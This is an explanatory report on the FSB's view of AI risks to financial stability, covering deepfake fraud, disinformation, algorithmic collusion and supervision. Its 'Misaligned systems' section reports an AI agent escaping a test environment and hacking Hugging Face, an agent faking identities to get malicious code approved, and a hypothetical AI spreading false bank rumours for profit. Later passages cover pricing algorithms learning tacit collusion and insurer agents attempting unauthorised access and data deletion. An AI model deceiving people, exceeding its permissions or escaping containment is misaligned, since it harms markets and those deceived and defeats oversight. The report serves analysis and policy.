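Generative AI can produce deepfakes, which imitate a person's voice or face. The FSB was concerned that criminals would use deepfakes and forged identity documents to pass banks' security checks or to deceive customers. A fraudster might open an account in the name of someone who doesn't exist, or call a customer in the voice of a relative who needs money. Fraudsters could also target firms by submitting fake evidence for an insurance claim or emailing a payment order that appears to come from an executive. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

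AI also helps banks detect fraud, which was one of its main uses in finance long before generative AI. The FSB still expected faking to outpace detection in the short run. Financial firms were slower than criminals to adopt the new tools, and methods for detecting synthetic content were immature and hard to use. A fraudster also needs only one fake to get through, and a bank that screens too strictly will turn away real customers.

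In US figures published in 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, a third more than in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, recorded $12.5 billion, an increase of 25%, although the number of reports barely changed. Among people who filed a report, the share who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. This could be because scams became more convincing, but it could also reflect a shift towards investment scams, where victims tend to lose more. Neither agency's total separates out fraud that used AI.

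UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put British payment fraud losses at about £1.17 billion in 2024, almost the same as the year before. British criminals had access to the same AI tools as American ones, so the tools alone can't explain the American increase. Banks' controls and the rules on who pays for a loss probably matter a great deal.

Fraud is also the least systemic of the dangers in this part of the FSB's report. The FBI's total is less than 1% of American banks' equity capital of more than $2 trillion, and victims bear much of the loss. The FSB said only that AI-driven fraud could have "non-trivial effects on certain aspects" of financial systems. Fraud would become a larger problem if banks could no longer trust remote identity checks, because much of banking depends on them. In November 2026 the FSB's members were discussing further work on AI and fraud.

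### Disinformation and the Pentagon image

The FSB warned that generative AI could help people spread false information convincing enough to cause a flash crash or a bank run. Someone might post a fake picture of a queue outside a bank, or a fake video of its chief executive admitting to losses.

The report's main example of disinformation was an image, probably AI-generated, that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense. It spread on social media on the morning of 22 May 2023, and local officials quickly denied that there was any explosion. CNN reported that the Dow Jones index fell by about 80 points, or roughly a quarter of one percent, between 10:06 and 10:10, and had fully recovered by 10:13.

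The timing suggests that the picture caused the fall, but share prices often move this much for no obvious reason, and one case can't rule out coincidence. If the picture was the cause, the episode shows that some traders or their software acted on false news before anyone had checked it, and that prices can recover as soon as the truth is known.

A bank run may not reverse so easily. A bank might owe its depositors $100 million but be able to raise only $80 million if it had to sell everything today. If everyone demands their money, those who arrive first are paid in full, and the last $20 million of deposits gets nothing. So a depositor who knows a rumour is false still has reason to withdraw if other people believe it. By the time the bank has disproved the rumour, it may have sold its assets at a loss. Deposit insurance, which guarantees deposits up to a limit, removes the incentive to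 withdraw for most households but not for companies with large balances.

The Pentagon image is poor evidence either way about whether disinformation is likely to cause a bank run. A false rumour about a bank would be harder to disprove than the image was, because few people can check a bank's accounts in an afternoon. But a healthy bank can usually borrow from its central bank while it answers a rumour. The fastest large run of recent years, in which depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, followed real losses that the bank had announced itself.

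The FSB also cited a May 2024 OpenAI report that found covert groups using the company's models to try to influence public opinion. It was unclear whether they had any meaningful success. Getting many people to see and believe a convincing fake was still difficult, even though making one had become easy.

### Misaligned systems

The FSB defines misaligned AI systems as those that do not work as intended or within the law. They are hard to rule out because an AI system pursues the objective it is given, and developers can't easily list in advance everything it must not do.

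The FSB illustrated the danger with a hypothetical case from a 2024 speech by Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks. A firm tells an AI system to maximise profit. The system short sells a bank's shares, which means borrowing and selling them with the aim of buying them back at a lower price. With no instruction to lie and no effective safeguard against it, the system then spreads false rumours about the bank to start a run, and profits when the shares fall.

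In 2024 this was speculation, but similar behaviour has since occurred in tests. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In another case that Pinsent Masons described, an agent created fake online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code. These agents were working on cybersecurity tasks and had no money to invest. But AI agents have now deceived outsiders to achieve an assigned goal, which is the hardest part of Hsu's scenario to believe.

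### Algorithms that learn to collude

The FSB's evidence of misaligned behaviour in markets came mostly from simulations of pricing and trading. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products to the same customers. Each firm used its own algorithm to set its price each round, and the algorithms could not communicate.

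They used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. For each situation (here, the prices both firms charged in the last round) and each price it might charge next, the algorithm keeps an estimate of its long-run profit. After every round it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

α controls how fast the algorithm learns, and δ controls the weight it gives future profit. At first the algorithm often tries prices at random, but over time it mostly picks the price with the highest estimate.

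Calvano and colleagues measured the firms' profits on a scale from 0%, what they would earn by competing, to 100%, what they would earn as a single monopoly. The algorithms typically reached 70% to 90%. In the main setting, the average was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the algorithms might have failed to learn that a lower price would win customers. The economists therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The firm that cut its price first usually lost more than it gained. This looks like a learned system of punishment, which is how human cartels enforce their agreements.

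Later work questioned how far this applies to real markets. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle in a simulated market where demand never changed. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the algorithm's workings in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argued in *Collusion by Mistake* (2024) that apparent collusion can arise without any clever strategy, when algorithms experiment too little and get stuck at high prices.

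The objection about speed is weaker for LLMs, which start with a lot of general knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had LLMs set prices in a similar market, and they reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. There is also some field evidence. Assad and colleagues, whom the FSB also cited, found that in German petrol markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only where all the stations appeared to have adopted pricing software.

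Collusion fits the FSB's definition of misalignment awkwardly, because a pricing algorithm that earns high profits is doing what its owner wanted. In many countries, competition law prohibits agreements between firms but not high prices that arise without one, so a firm could benefit from such an algorithm without breaking the law.

Petrol prices are also not closely related to financial stability. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied a more relevant case in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), where Q-learning algorithms traded an asset in a simulated market. Each algorithm had private information about the asset's value, while other traders bought and sold at random. Informed traders who compete buy heavily when an asset is too cheap, which quickly corrects the price. If they all hold back, the price stays wrong for longer and they earn more.

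The algorithms learned to hold back in two different ways. When there was little random trading, they could tell from the price whether someone had traded too aggressively, and they punished this much as the pricing algorithms did. When there was a lot of random trading, they could not punish anyone because they could not tell who had moved the price. But when an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the algorithm was left with a low estimate of the profit from such trades, so it stopped making them and never learned that they were profitable on average. In both cases prices became less accurate and the market less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price.

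A less liquid market is less able to absorb a wave of selling, though lower liquidity alone is not a crisis. The learning error is the more troubling finding for regulators because it involves no agreement or punishment that they could detect. It requires only that several traders' algorithms make the same mistake, which is more likely if firms rely on the same few models.

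## Supervisors' experience: model risk, missing data and the recommendations

Banks were losing money on bad models long before generative AI, and supervisors have examined bank models for years. Of the four main vulnerabilities the FSB identifies, supervisors probably know model risk best from their own work. Their experience supports the fairly modest claim that AI makes familiar checks harder. They know much less about how widely firms use AI and how much they depend on it.

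### Why AI models are hard to check

Model-risk standards typically call for a firm to validate a model, monitor it in use, assess the quality of its data and compare its results with actual outcomes (outcomes analysis). For example, before a bank relies on a credit model, someone who did not build it examines its method and data. If the model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank counts the defaults a year later. If the rate is 5%, the bank looks for the fault.

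AI can hinder all of these steps, as the Financial Stability Board explained in 2024. A validator who can't tell how a model turns inputs into outputs can still test its results, but can't judge whether the method behind them is sound. For example, a credit model might depend on a pattern that held only while interest rates were low, and still pass tests on data from those years. Validators must also be independent of the developers and know enough to challenge them, and such people are hard to find for very complex models. The FSB thought significant errors might be more likely in a crisis, when staff would also have to diagnose and fix them fastest.

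A bank that builds a credit model from its own records can check those records for mistakes. If it uses a pre-trained LLM, it often can't see the training data. Even when it can, the data may include images and social media posts, which banks have little experience evaluating.

Undisclosed training data can also make a bank's tests unreliable. Suppose a bank tests whether an LLM can predict share prices from company news published in 2022. If the training data included later articles about those companies, the model may be reproducing known outcomes instead of predicting them, and the bank cannot easily check.

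Outcomes analysis is harder for LLMs because they usually produce text, and text such as a contract summary has no single correct version to compare it with. The FSB considered error rates for such output more difficult, though not impossible, to calculate. LLMs also hallucinate, which means they produce false answers that sound confident.

Suppose a bank's LLM writes 100,000 summaries a year, and reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So even after checking 300 summaries, the bank can't confidently rule out 1,000 faulty ones a year. This also assumes that reviewers catch every error, which is optimistic when hallucinations look just like correct answers.

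Weak governance makes all this worse, especially if a firm has nobody who can evaluate the AI it adopts.

The FSB held that existing model-risk standards still apply to firms that use AI. It cited American guidance from 2011, Hong Kong's AI principles from 2019 and British principles for banks from 2023. A bank is responsible for its model whether the model is a short formula or a neural network. If the bank can't validate the model properly, it can add other controls, give the model a smaller role or not use it. Some standards already recommend ways to limit risk when data are scarce or unavailable.

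The FSB convincingly explained what can go wrong with AI models, but it gave no figures for losses from them or for how often supervisors had found faults in them. In 2025 it suggested that authorities track these findings and sort them by cause, such as poor validation or poor data.

### What supervisors can't see

The FSB said AI's effect on financial stability was hard to judge because the technology was changing quickly and authorities had little data on its use. The data they had tended to be irregular snapshots of narrow groups of firms. They had even less data on firms that face little or no regulation. For example, little is known about hedge funds' strategies, although a few funds claim to rely solely on AI.

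More data would not help much without people who can interpret them. The FSB cited a survey of 64 financial regulators, most of which reported lacking skills in data science and essential IT. Central banks' cyber experts had similar concerns.

SupTech could relieve some of the pressure. The share of surveyed authorities that used it rose by five percentage points between 2022 and 2023. Supervisors were testing or using AI to find relevant passages in inspection documents, draft inspection reports and analyse what executives say on earnings calls. Researchers had also proposed using generative AI to simulate how social media might contribute to a bank run, and to help design stress tests. But a supervisor who relies on an LLM's summary of an inspection file has the same problem with hallucinations as a bank, and needs some of the same scarce skills to deal with it.

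The best evidence on the data gap comes from a survey of members that the Financial Stability Board ran in early 2025 for its report on monitoring AI. The survey received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, most commonly by surveying firms, and a small majority of those surveys were voluntary. Fewer than half of respondents collected data annually and none did so more often, which is slow for a technology that can change a great deal between surveys.

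Authorities knew even less about the vulnerabilities. Many asked firms about their outside suppliers and how they governed AI. Many also collected reports of cyber incidents, but it could be hard to tell which involved AI. Only a few tracked market correlations. To do this well, an authority would need to know which firms use which models and separate the models' influence from the influence of news everyone reads.

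The respondents described three main obstacles:

- **Definitions.** Authorities define AI differently, and a few have no specific definition. Firms differ too: if a firm buys a model and modifies it, one may call it a third-party model and another may call it internal. Two countries could therefore report different levels of dependence on suppliers even if their firms behaved identically.
- **Cost and scope.** Surveys take time for both sides, often need follow-up interviews, and suffer from selection bias when they are voluntary. Many AI suppliers are also outside financial supervisors' remit.
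- **Criticality.** To judge how much a failure would matter, an authority has to understand how AI fits into a firm's operations and how many other firms depend on the same supplier. A questionnaire may not be enough for this.

Shorter, simpler surveys may avoid some of the cost. One authority achieved a very high response rate in a voluntary survey, which it credited to simple questions that firms with little to report could answer easily. Other members recommended asking only a few high-value questions.

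The FSB proposed direct indicators, which measure AI use or a vulnerability itself, and proxy indicators, which provide indirect evidence. An inventory of firms' AI uses, sorted by activity, type of AI and importance, is a direct indicator of adoption. Patent applications, job postings and technology spending are proxies. Proxies are cheaper to collect because authorities can often get them without asking firms for anything, but they can mislead. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI patent applications in ten years, but AI's share of their applications levelled off in the last three years of that period, while generative AI was spreading through finance. A supervisor who watched only patents might have thought interest had stalled.

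The FSB offered only proxies for market correlations. Authorities could count the firms that use each popular pre-trained model, look for statistical links between AI adoption and price swings, or find out how much autonomy firms give their models in key markets. The count seems the most practical place to start. It would show where many firms could make the same mistake, but not whether they trade alike.

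### The three recommendations

The 2024 report ends with three recommendations. The FSB wrote that it, the standard-setting bodies and national authorities "may wish to":

1. Consider ways to address gaps in data and information, both for monitoring AI use in the financial system and for assessing what it means for financial stability. The FSB suggested surveys, reporting by regulated firms, public disclosures, and more contact with AI developers and academics.
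2. Assess whether current regulatory and supervisory frameworks adequately address the vulnerabilities in the report, both domestically and internationally. The FSB added that authorities could consider whether rules for different sectors treat competitors fairly, including banks and new fintech firms.
3. Consider ways to enhance their regulatory and supervisory capabilities for overseeing AI in finance. They could share information and good practices across countries and sectors, involve data and privacy authorities, and make more use of SupTech.

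The recommendations are worded very mildly. They set no deadlines and no test of success, and an authority could satisfy two of them just by considering something. The FSB's lack of legal power doesn't fully explain this, because it can still say what authorities "should" do without being able to enforce it. In October 2025 it used that word, writing that the FSB and standard-setting bodies "should continue to support" national monitoring and work towards more comparable definitions and indicators.

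That 2025 report was the main follow-up on data. It gave authorities a set of indicators to choose from and showed how to use them in a case study of AI suppliers. The FSB's next major project on AI was guidance for firms. The 2024 recommendations had not been addressed directly to them. The recommendation with the most at stake for firms is to assess whether existing rules are adequate, and neither project did this in full.

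### The 12 sound practices

The FSB published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation on 10 June 2026, with comments due by 22 July. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the work. The FSB's questions included whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI, and it requested more case studies, particularly from firms other than banks.

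The final version appeared on 15 October. This table summarises the practices listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The first four concern the whole organisation, and the other eight concern AI systems from selection to daily use.

| Practice | What a firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Fit AI to its strategy and appetite for risk, with oversight from senior leaders |
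| 2. Governance and accountability | Make clear who is responsible for AI and its risks |
| 3. AI risk management | Add AI to existing risk frameworks and keep records of its use |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Update controls and skills as AI changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Assess each use before deployment and throughout its life |
| 6. Technology selection | Choose models that suit the task and its risks |
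| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Favour explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where transparency is limited |
| 9. Performance management | Test and monitor systems regularly |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Defend against attacks specific to AI |
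| 12. Third-party risk management | Manage dependence on outside suppliers, including concentration and continuity of service |

Much of this is ordinary model-risk management applied to AI. The practice on explainability is a compromise that allows a firm to use an opaque model if it adds other safeguards. Human oversight has become more important as firms adopt AI agents. In a case study in the final report, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. A firm that checked only the accuracy of an agent's answers could miss this kind of failure.

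According to DIGIT, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks between June and October. It kept the number of practices at 12 and kept them voluntary, so the changes look more like added detail than a new approach. Firms can adapt the practices to their size and risks, with stronger safeguards for large institutions and critical functions.

Andrew Bailey presented the finished practices in his letter of 12 October to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, before their meeting in Bangkok. Basar reported that the FSB said safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of its agenda in 2027. The letter also introduced a consultation on modernising regulation and supervision to make them more efficient and more focused on risk.

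Voluntary practices can still affect what firms do if supervisors start asking about them. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the FSB's practices to influence supervisors and advised financial institutions to compare their own governance with them. It also suggested keeping a central inventory of AI systems. If many firms kept one, supervisors could collect the data they lack much more easily.

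### Whether existing rules are enough

Most model-risk rules are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to a model whatever technology it uses. In 2024 the FSB said that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities but might need more work. There is still disagreement over whether those frameworks need rules written specifically for AI.

The FSB (2026) published roughly 120 responses to its consultation on the sound practices, many of them from banks, trade associations and technology companies. The industry groups' responses were generally favourable. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large financial firms, welcomed the recognition that firms can adapt their existing processes, according to its summary of its response. It also asked the FSB to keep coordinating with standard-setting bodies to keep firms from facing conflicting rules in different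 jurisdictions. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' association, similarly supported a technology-neutral and proportionate approach, and said its comments were not meant to propose additional requirements.

There are some strong arguments for technology-neutral rules. AI changes faster than legislation, so a rule written for the models of 2024 might have been a poor fit for the agents of 2026. A rule that applied only to AI would also encourage disputes about what counts as AI, which the authorities in the FSB's survey could not agree on.

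Others wanted authorities to do more. The EU's lawmakers agreed on an AI Act in December 2023 because, in the FSB's account, they thought existing legislation could not deal with problems such as the opacity of general-purpose models. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see" approach, and called for AI-specific stress tests and clearer guidance for firms. EthicAI, which assesses how organisations manage AI, wrote in its *Response to Consultation* that it sees a gap between what organisations attest to and what an outside assessor finds. It sells such assessments, so it has an interest in more demand for them, just as banks have an interest in fewer rules. But its point is reasonable, because supervisors learn much of what they know about AI from the firms themselves.

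British regulators have responded to their critics mainly with guidance. The FCA reviewed AI in retail finance after the MPs' criticism, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026). In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects good and poor practices drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI testing programmes. It was meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Such guidance helps firms that are unsure what the rules require, but it does less to stop firms misreporting what they do.

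Some supervisors elsewhere whom the FSB interviewed for its 2025 report also acknowledged that neutral rules can make it hard to assess risks that AI heightens, such as poor explainability and undisclosed training data. They still preferred to keep such rules unless AI-specific ones became necessary, and were confident that they could monitor AI's risks in the meantime. That confidence is hard to reconcile with how little data the authorities in the same report were collecting.

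Existing rules seem adequate for deciding who is responsible when a bank's model fails. They are weaker where a bank needs information that only its supplier has, because the bank's duty to validate a model doesn't oblige the supplier to disclose anything. A large bank might be able to insist on disclosure in its contract, but a small one probably can't.

Model-risk rules also apply to each firm separately. Fifty banks could each validate the same credit model, document it properly and pass their examinations, yet all refuse the same borrowers because of a flaw that the tests did not reveal. Stricter validation at each bank would make such a flaw less likely, but a supervisor would also need to know that all fifty were using the same model.
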